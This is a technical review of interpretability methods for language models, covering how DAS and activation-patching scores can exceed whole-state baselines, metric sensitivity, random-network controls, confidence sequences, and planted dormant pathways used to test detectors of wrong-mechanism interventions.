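One of their examples is a short film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", which the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B has to sum up as "great" or "terrible". This is the base input, and the source input is a matching negative review. Let $z$ be the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "great". The total effect $T$ is the change in $z$ when the researchers replace the whole input:

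$$T = z(\text{source}) - z(\text{base})$$

The reference is whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at a chosen place and involves no learning. At the readout, the state at the last position after the last layer, its effect is exactly $T$ by construction, so it is a good standard for comparison. DAS, which learns the direction to patch, found one direction in the 896-dimensional readout with an effect of $3.0\,T$.

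To see what this implies, let $\Delta$ be the source state minus the base state, and let $w$ be the gradient of $z$, the vector that points where $z$ rises fastest. A small change $v$ in the state then changes $z$ by about $w \cdot v$. This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it ignores curvature. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 adds $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$ to the state, so its effect is

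$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Now take a full set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$ at right angles to one another. Together their components make up $\Delta$, so their effects add up to the effect $G$ of whole-state patching:

$$\sum_j e(d_j) \approx w \cdot \sum_j (d_j \cdot \Delta)\,d_j = w \cdot \Delta \approx G$$

The same sum holds for averages over many pairs. At the readout $G = T$, so if one direction contributes $3.0\,T$, everything at right angles to it must contribute about $-2.0\,T$. Yao and colleagues measured recoveries for the agreement head in Pythia-1b that also fit this rule. The learned direction recovers 71 per cent and the rest recovers −3 per cent, which add up to the 68 per cent for the whole output.

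The remainder can be negative even when no other mechanism in the network opposes the first, as an example with two dimensions shows. Suppose the input changes only the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, while the output depends equally on both, so $w = (1, 1)$. Whole-state patching changes $z$ by 1, and so does patching along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the input changes the state. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, about $(0.92, 0.38)$, changes $z$ by 1.21, because it also moves the state by 0.35 on the second coordinate, which the input never changes. The remaining direction has an effect of −0.21 only because it moves the second coordinate back.

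The size of the possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between the average change in the state and the gradient. If all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest effect of any single direction is

$$\frac{e_{\max}}{G} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 45 degrees the formula gives 1.21, as in the example. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the readout, for which the formula gives about 3.3. The formula requires no trained direction, and its prediction was typically within 2.1 to 5.6 per cent of the largest effect they could find, depending on the model. The proof-checking program Lean verified all the first-order results.

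### Changing only the training objective

DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises, even when the effect exceeds what the network itself would produce. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore retrained DAS from the same random starting directions, but with a squared error that is smallest when each pair's effect equals its own $T$.

They did this at the readout in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, covering 1,168 combinations of model and task. With cross-entropy, the effect was significantly above $T$ in 1,103 of them, and each model's median was between 1.64$T$ and 3.00$T$. With squared error, the effect was typically within 3 per cent of $T$. The network, the data and the kind of patch were the same, so the difference came from the loss.

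This experiment alone doesn't exclude a second explanation, that the state contains two features with opposing effects and cross-entropy picks out the helpful one. In some agreement tasks, the two inputs differ in the noun as well as in its number ("senators" against "minister"), so the change of noun could be working against the change in number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that differ only in number, and DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. However, these pairs can't separate number from other features of the plural form.

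Inside the network, patching the whole state at one position may not restore the total effect $T$, because other positions also carry information. Patching can also restore more than $T$, as in Pythia-410m, where copying the states at two words in one layer restored about 120 per cent of it. The reference inside the network is therefore $G$, the effect measured at the same place, rather than 100 per cent of $T$.

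At the word "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 $T$, while patching the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 $T$. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change in the input could reach. Much of this excess depends on attention. A learned patch can make later heads attend more strongly to the patched position, even where whole-state patching would leave their attention nearly unchanged. Holding all later attention weights at their base-run values removed 58 per cent of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its effect.

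Here too, the effect depended on the target. Training with a squared error toward $T$ produced an excess much like that of cross-entropy, while training with one toward $G$ gave an effect close to $G$. The best evidence that the excess is geometric comes from directions computed without training. Outside the indirect-object task, patching along the average difference between the two classes of input gave 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two gave 2.11 times.

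A wrong direction can still produce an effect of the right size. In the two-dimensional example, patching along the gradient also gives exactly 1, although half of the movement is along a coordinate that the input never changes. We also can't tell from the size of an effect whether an excess comes from a latent ability of the network or from artificial use of a pathway that is dormant in normal runs.

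### Published scores beside the reference

CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues (2024), ranks seven methods for finding features on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS came first, typically scoring two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz later found that the released code had swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, simpler methods such as the difference of means rose to about the level of whole-state patching, while DAS stayed above it. They also rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and found that DAS's entire lead came from scoring higher than whole-state patching at the same places, so DAS had not found a better place to intervene.

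CausalGym also reports selectivity, a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. DAS typically beat whole-state patching on selectivity only in the two smallest of nine models. At least one of the benchmark's conclusions still held, though. The path that Arora and colleagues had traced for words like "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, also appeared where whole-state patching had its largest effects.

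Tigges and colleagues (2024) published a second such result, a score of 109.8 per cent for a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b. Their code patched the direction at every position of a layer. Copying the whole state at those positions gives exactly 100 per cent. In the re-run the score was 114.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 85.0 to 137.4 that allows for the choice of the best layer. The interval includes 100, so the excess could be chance, which nobody could have known from the score alone.

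Benchmarks that use accuracy can hide an excess completely. With IIA, effects of $1.0\,T$ and $3.0\,T$ both count as successes if they are large enough to change the answer. At the readout, DAS and whole-state patching both got every pair right in 317 of the cases where DAS exceeded $T$.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect $e$:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also measure how much the place adds when another region of the same layer is patched too, and use the larger value, $G^*$.
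2. Report the ratio $e/G^*$. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective selected, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If $G^*$ is not clearly above zero but $e$ is, don't conclude that the network uses the place.

They also recommend holding attention fixed in every case, to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. The results for the film review, in multiples of $T$, look like this:

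| Place | Whole state, $G^*$ | DAS, $e$ | DAS with attention fixed | $e/G^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 8.5 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | – |

DAS effects alone make "cherished" at layer 10 look more important than "sweet" at layer 8, while whole-state patching gives the opposite order. A ratio below 1 doesn't count against a direction, because $G^*$ may include an effect that the place has only in combination with another region.

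The check takes little compute, since it needs at most five patched runs per pair and no gradients. Its main limitation is that $G^*$ considers at most two regions of a layer and only the last token of each, so it can miss an effect that is spread more widely. The theory behind the check is an approximation that is more accurate at the readout than elsewhere. At 4,894 places inside the network, at least one DAS run exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. But the check compares measured effects and doesn't depend on the approximation.

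### Metrics, corruptions and ablations

Researchers already knew that scores can change without any training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the other replaces the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the scores peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model looks up the fact. With a replacement subject, the peak almost vanished. When they varied the number of blocks restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a replacement subject.

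Noise probably breaks parts of the computation that a replacement leaves intact. In the indirect-object task, the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small normally give the correct name 58 per cent of their attention. After noise was added, they gave one name 26 per cent and the other 21. Restoring the signal that normally directs these heads brought back the full logit difference when the corruption was a swapped name, but only about half when it was noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak, however.

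The choice of metric also affected where the fact seemed to be. Patching at the subject's last token had 4.33 times the total effect of patching at its middle tokens when the effect was measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when it was measured by the logit difference.

Probability can also miss heads that suppress the correct name. After a name swap, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. A head counted as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a head that lowers the probability meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads known to suppress the correct name scored −0.022, so it was missed. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such floor, revealed both heads.

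Circuit scores depend on similar choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the indirect-object circuit, whose original faithfulness score was 87 per cent. They varied whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, whether to use average activations or activations from another prompt, and whether to ablate at every token or only at the tokens specified in the circuit's description. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The combination closest to the circuit's description, which ablated single connections at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100 per cent.

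Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 per cent, but averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores for their circuit. The scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

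Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a hand-written program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which excludes the connection from the circuit, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys the information, which includes it. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods all found it perfectly.

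Requiring every metric to give the same score would therefore be too strict. A claim about a circuit should include the condition the ablation sets, as in "these heads choose between the names, given that the model is about to write a name". But a score can't support a conclusion that changes with a choice that shouldn't matter, such as the order of averaging.

### What a random network scores

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs similar controls, and recommends running the same method on networks with random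 weights.

Let $s$ be the score for the trained network and $s_1, \dots, s_B$ the scores for $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \geq s\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random copies reaches the trained network's score, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words themselves, and knowing that a word is "the", for example, largely determines its part of speech.

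The choice of what to randomise determines what a random baseline tests. In a study of whether Pythia-160m represents the locations of places, researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. The trained layers raised this figure slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 38 per cent. This is evidence that the trained layers learned something about geography beyond what the word vectors contain, which a comparison with guessing could not show.

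In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on the features that sparse autoencoders extract. A common way to score a feature is to have a language model describe it from examples, then test whether the description helps a model pick out the tokens that activate the feature. For Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, features from randomised networks often scored about as well as those from trained networks. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell almost to chance.

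The score measures how well someone can describe a feature, not whether the network learned it. Many features from the random networks responded to only one or a few particular tokens, so a description such as "active on the word 'cat'" was accurate. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random networks in small models, so the severity of the problem varies with model size.

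Interventions also need a random-network baseline. Arora and colleagues noticed that DAS found causal effects in a newly initialised model. But a random network can't replace whole-state patching as a reference, because it shows only whether training increased the score, while whole-state patching shows how much of the effect the trained network produces at that location. A direction could score higher than those found in any random network and still have three times the effect of patching the whole state that contains it.

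### Putting an interval on the score

IIA comes from a finite sample of swaps, and often from a search that starts at random, yet researchers usually report it as a single number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such scores as estimates of a population average. The researcher states a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a distribution $\Pi$ of interventions. If $Y(X, I)$ is the score between 0 and 1 for input $X$ and intervention $I$, the quantity to estimate is

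$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[Y(X, I)]$$

For IIA, $Y$ is 1 when the swap gives the predicted output and 0 otherwise. With $n$ independent tests, fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the sample average within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 1,000 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points, so a lead of two points on a benchmark could be sampling error.

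Researchers often look at results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too narrow. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often someone checks. In one kind, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit for each possible average $m$ and makes a series of bets that the true average is not $m$. If $m$ is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rules out every $m$ against which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval.

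These intervals are much narrower when the scores vary little. In one test, a researcher would have needed 64 samples to certify that a simplified network agreed with the original at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with 1,141 for a version based on Hoeffding's inequality. For five circuits with 3 to 13 heads in the indirect-object task, the estimated recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 samples, the margins were about 0.070 with the Hoeffding version and 0.005 with betting. Even with the narrower margins, the intervals for the smallest and largest circuits overlapped slightly. To compare two candidates, Asiaee recommends testing them on the same samples. If someone scans many heads and reports the best, the intervals also need a correction for the number of heads.

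The result depends heavily on $\Pi$. Asiaee simplified a small network for recognising handwritten digits by keeping only the 256 most variable of the 512 units in one layer. The test took a random selection of the remaining units, replaced their values with those from a run on another image in both the original and the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and 68.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Both figures are correct, but each measures the simplified network's fidelity only at that swap rate. The choice of metric made a significant difference only at the higher rate.

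A narrow interval around a score doesn't show that the score is well defined. The method needs bounded scores, so Asiaee cuts recovery off at 0 and 1. A direction with an effect of $3.0\,T$ would then receive a perfect score with a narrow interval, and the report would omit the excess. Similarly, the recovery of 0.964 for a circuit of three name movers doesn't mean that three heads do the whole task, because their restored outputs already include what earlier heads computed. Asiaee acknowledges that the method deals with estimation and doesn't establish whether an explanation captures the causal structure.

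### Detecting a feature and changing behaviour

A feature direction can be scored on detection, meaning how well it distinguishes cases of a concept, or on intervention, meaning how strongly it changes the model's behaviour. Even a well-measured score may cover only one of these. Drechsel and Herbold (2026) tested directions for both in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*. They derived each concept from contrasts such as "she" against "he" in the same sentence. They built directions from activations, from gradients with respect to activations and from gradients with respect to weights, and for each they either averaged the differences or trained a small network to extract a single feature.

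Across 15 tasks and ten language models, averaged differences in activations gave the best detection, while averaged weight gradients gave the strongest interventions. Activation gradients kept most of the advantage in intervention, so most of it didn't depend on changing the weights. Training the small network instead of taking an average made detection consistently worse and didn't consistently improve intervention.

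The geometry that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe suggests a reason. Inputs are easiest to tell apart along the direction in which their states differ most consistently, but a step of fixed length changes the output most along the gradient. If the angle between these directions is 79.7 degrees, a step along the average difference has only about 18 per cent of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient. That angle comes from other tasks and only from the readout, so the explanation is plausible but not established. The geometry does mean that weak steering is poor evidence that a model ignores a feature. To first order, patching along the average difference still gives the full effect $T$, because the state naturally moves a long way in that direction.

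## Can an intervention give the right answer through the wrong mechanism?

A learned direction can have an effect of exactly the right size while working through a route the network never uses on natural inputs. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* how to build such a direction from two others that each have no effect when patched alone.

### Combining two directions that do nothing

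Suppose that part of a network's state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but it is causally disconnected, meaning that no later component reads it. The second is dormant, meaning that later components read it and a positive value would promote "are", but it is 0 on every natural input.

A singular base run then has the state (−1, 0) and a plural source run has (1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0). Subspace patching along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds only the part of this difference along $v$, which is (1, 1). Each coordinate therefore increases by 1, half the original difference in the first coordinate.

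| What the patch copies | State afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None, because nothing reads it |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None, because both runs have 0 there |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
| The direction $v$ | (0, 1) | Promotes "are" |

The difference between the runs comes from the disconnected coordinate, but it affects the output through the dormant one. No natural input produces the state (0, 1). With another mixture, $v = (\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$, the dormant coordinate would move by $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$ times the original difference. That factor reaches its maximum of one half at 45 degrees, so a search for large effects should find a direction that mixes the two coordinates roughly equally.

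A network with only three hidden neurons can have this weakness. In one version of the example, an input $x$ gives them the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the network copies its input through the third neuron. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from another input $x'$ adds $(x' - x)/2$ to the second neuron. The output weight doubles this change, so the network outputs exactly $x + (x' - x) = x'$. Patching the whole hidden state also gives $x'$, so comparing effect sizes, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, would not reveal the problem.

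### An unused block between two groups of heads

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same structure in GPT-2 small's handling of indirect objects. In the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers in layers 9 to 11 a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups, but it isn't part of the circuit.

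An MLP block expands the state into a larger number of hidden neurons and then compresses them with an output matrix. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 hidden neurons feed into 768 outputs, so the matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 independent directions along which changes do not affect the block's output. This disconnection follows from the algebra, so the explanation can be tested. If a direction works through the dormant route, removing its null-space part should remove most of its effect.

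The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the position signal among the block's hidden neurons, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on prompts with the same two names in the opposite order. In the table below, 100 per cent means the patch removed the average preference for the correct name over the repeated one, and a higher figure means it reversed the preference. For the residual stream, the null space is that of the weights the name movers use to read the signal.

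| Patch at the last token | Fall in preference | Preferences flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the preference for that answer. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of this effect. The block's output carried little information about position in ordinary runs but a great deal after the patch. Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on a block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This reduced the preference even more than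 patching the direction in the real block did, so the result depends more on the block's location than on its learned weights.

The direction in the residual stream looks genuine. It keeps most of its effect when its null-space part is removed, and the heads known to send the position signal were the only components in layers 5 to 8 whose output along it differed between the two name orders. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that intervening on the direction has a larger effect than intervening on the whole state, but the training objective alone can cause this.

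Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common because it requires only two components that communicate through the residual stream with an unused MLP block between them. The block's output matrix can write in almost any direction of the residual stream, including the one that carries the signal, which provides a dormant direction. Its input matrix preserves most of what it reads, which provides a direction that correlates with the signal. In GPT-2 small, a linear regression on the hidden neurons explained on average 71 per cent of the variance in the residual stream's value along random directions. They acknowledge that this is an argument from plausibility, and they showed the full effect on only two tasks.

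### A patch that amounts to a weight edit

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). For 40 pairs of facts, the researchers trained a direction in one MLP block so that patching along it would make a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" yield the answer for another subject. Many of these patches changed the answer, but patching the whole block had a negligible effect, as did patching the direction without its null-space part.

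Each of these patches has an exact counterpart among rank-one edits, which change a fact by adding the product of two vectors to a weight matrix. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the hidden activations at the last token of the two subjects, and let $W$ be the block's output matrix. Patching from $B$ into $A$ along $v$ changes the block's output by the vector

$$a = \big(v \cdot (u_B - u_A)\big)\,Wv$$

Now replace the matrix with $W + ab^\top$. On the input $u_A$, the new term contributes $a\,(b \cdot u_A)$, which equals $a$ whenever $b \cdot u_A = 1$. The edited block therefore produces the same output at that token as the patched one. Many vectors $b$ satisfy the condition. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products between hidden neurons, the choice that disturbs other inputs least is

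$$b = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}u_A}{u_A^\top\Sigma^{-1}u_A}$$

The patch and the weight edit match exactly at only one token, because the patch acts only there, while the edit is permanent and acts at every token. In the paper's tests, the two methods still changed about the same share of facts. A weight edit can therefore put a new answer in a block that never stored the old one, which may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers where they had failed to locate them.

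### What the inventors of DAS dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think the patches reveal facts about how networks distribute information across neurons, and that a good method ought to find these facts. Several of them developed DAS, including Atticus Geiger, who is also an author of the published version of the paper they criticise.

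Their technical objection is that the null-space test also rejects the correct answer. In the three-neuron network, the output weights are (0, 2, 1) and the correct direction is the third neuron, (0, 0, 1). Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third neuron gives 5, but patching with what remains gives only 1.8, a loss of 80 per cent of the effect. The test would therefore classify the third neuron as an illusion too, although everyone agrees that it carries the input to the output.

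The calculation is correct, but the network may be too simple to support the conclusion. It has only one output, so removing the null-space part of any direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The supposedly illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the correct direction keeps. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as the original code did, restores the full effect of both directions, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make matters worse. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. It may still distinguish them in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs.

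Their deeper point concerns the choice of coordinates. Take the sum and the difference of the first two neurons as new coordinates, and the same network appears to copy its input three times, with one copy subtracted:

$$x + x - x = x$$

In these coordinates the suspicious direction varies with the input and affects the output on every run, so no part of it is dormant. The two descriptions predict the same ordinary behaviour for the network. A researcher who prefers the first needs some reason to treat individual neurons or blocks as the real units. In GPT-2 that reason comes from earlier work on the circuit, not from patching a direction.

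In their reply, Wu and colleagues also discuss the experiments. The direction in the MLP block flipped only 4.2 per cent of the preferences, which they count as a failure to find anything. In their own work on Alpaca, DAS reached an IIA of around 85 per cent even on unfamiliar inputs. A large fall in preference can also leave the model's answer unchanged. If a patch lowers the probability of one of two names from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for that name over the other falls by about 50 per cent, but the model still gives the same answer.

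Makelov and colleagues reasonably respond that the position signal comes from four heads and goes mainly to three others, so changing a single component should rarely flip the answer, even if the component is important. A patch that removes nearly half of the preference would make the block look like a major part of the circuit. Still, someone who chose a location by IIA wouldn't have chosen this block. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP block. They also traced most of the signal to that layer's attention heads, where it was spread so widely that no single head scored above zero.

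The fact-editing experiment is more vulnerable. The researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The corresponding causal model is "return the source's answer", which doesn't describe how the network recalls facts. Many directions could probably satisfy it. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on others. Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

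Both groups accept that these directions exist, and Wu and colleagues agree that unused blocks will often contain them. The dispute is partly about what to call a case where patching the direction shifts GPT-2's preference, but the block almost certainly doesn't carry the position signal in ordinary runs. The empirical question is harder to settle. It is whether a well-trained direction with a high score on new examples ever gets that score through a dormant route in a real model.

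Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where later layers have no connection that bypasses the patched state, and checking what a direction does beyond its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first recommendation and adds another safeguard by dividing the state into subspaces that carry as little information about one another as possible, rather than looking for large effects. In the two-coordinate example, each of the natural states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has the same value along $v$ as along the direction perpendicular to it. Each value determines the other, so the method would avoid separating these two directions.

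### States that no input produces

Activating a dormant direction is one way to put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions routinely put networks into such states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, $r\sqrt{2}$ from its centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid the problem, and we have no reason to expect a network's states to form one.

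They also measured the divergence produced by three interventions: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with Boundless DAS. In all three cases, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. Some divergence has no consequences, so this doesn't invalidate the methods. If the next weight matrix cancels a change, for example, the rest of the network runs exactly as before. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

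A worked example shows how easily harmless and pernicious cases can look alike. A small network reads a state with four coordinates. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units read the state, and the network answers "A" if any of them is active. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

which is 0 for all four natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector turns both B inputs into "A". For (0, 0, 1, 1), the vector activates the first unit, which is also active for one of the natural A inputs. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it activates only the third unit, because the fourth coordinate falls to −0.5, a value that it never has naturally. The output is the same in both cases, but only the first success involves a unit that the network normally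 uses to recognise class A.

Hidden activity can also have delayed consequences. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class and a signal from the surrounding context. When the signal strength is 0.9, all natural inputs keep their usual answers, but the input that activated the third unit switches to the new class. An intervention that seems to work properly in one context may therefore fail in another, and nobody can test every context.

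Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Which unit responds doesn't matter if the claim is only that adding the vector makes the network answer "A", but it matters a great deal if the claim is that natural A inputs produce the answer in the same way. Even a change in the null space could mislead someone studying the separate multiplications inside the matrix.

Their remedy is an extra training objective that keeps patched states close to natural ones. For each swap, the researcher collects natural states in which the variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and averages them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. With $\hat{h}$ as the patched state, the counterfactual latent loss is

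$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

The first term penalises distance from the target and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as it. DAS then minimises its usual loss plus a multiple of this one. In Alpaca, a small multiple reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, a version that used only this kind of loss and ignored the output cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was above 99 per cent either way. The directions this version found also worked better on unfamiliar classes.

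However, the loss reduces harmless divergence as well as pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues admit they have no reliable way to tell them apart. Their tentative procedure is to isolate the part of a patched state that nearby natural states can't account for, add it to other natural states, and classify it as pernicious if the output changes.

### Planting a wrong mechanism on purpose

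Testing such a procedure requires interventions known to work for the wrong reason, and nobody knows which ones do in an ordinary model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after prompts like "The king from Paris said that".

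A planted unit sits in a layer above the intervention. If $\tilde{x}$ is the input to that layer's MLP block and $u$ is a direction, its activation is

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

The threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any prompt in the benchmark, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention can activate the unit by pushing the state beyond its usual range. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four arrangements.

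| Pathway | What the units do when active |
|---|---|
| Silent | Write directly towards particular output words |
| Hijack | Drive one existing neuron |
| Distributed | Drive 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | Drive 128 existing neurons, each capped at its natural limits |

The in-range pathway is the hardest to detect because every neuron has an ordinary value and only the combination of values is unusual. Switching off the planted units shows whether any given intervention needed them. If the intervention produced the intended answer only with the units on, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

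Measuring how far the patched state lies from natural states failed to identify such cases. Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. A likely reason is that a small change to the state is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

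### Clamping the neurons downstream

Liu and Chen propose a measure that looks at what happens after the intervention. It works as follows:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron's activation at the last token on natural prompts, separately for each answer and leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at either end.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference, $\text{LD}$.
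3. Run it again, but force each of these neurons to stay within its natural range for that answer. Call the new logit difference $\text{LD}_\Pi$.
4. Compare the loss with the size of a typical logit difference on natural prompts:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median}\,|\text{LD}(x)|}$$

HPC stands for Hidden-Pathway Contribution. Suppose that an intervention gives a logit difference of 5, clamping reduces it to 1, and the natural median is 4. HPC is then (5 − 1)/4 = 1, which means that unusual activity contributed as much as the model's preference on a typical prompt. If a change has no effect on later layers, the runs with and without clamping are identical and HPC is 0. HPC can be computed without knowing which units were planted.

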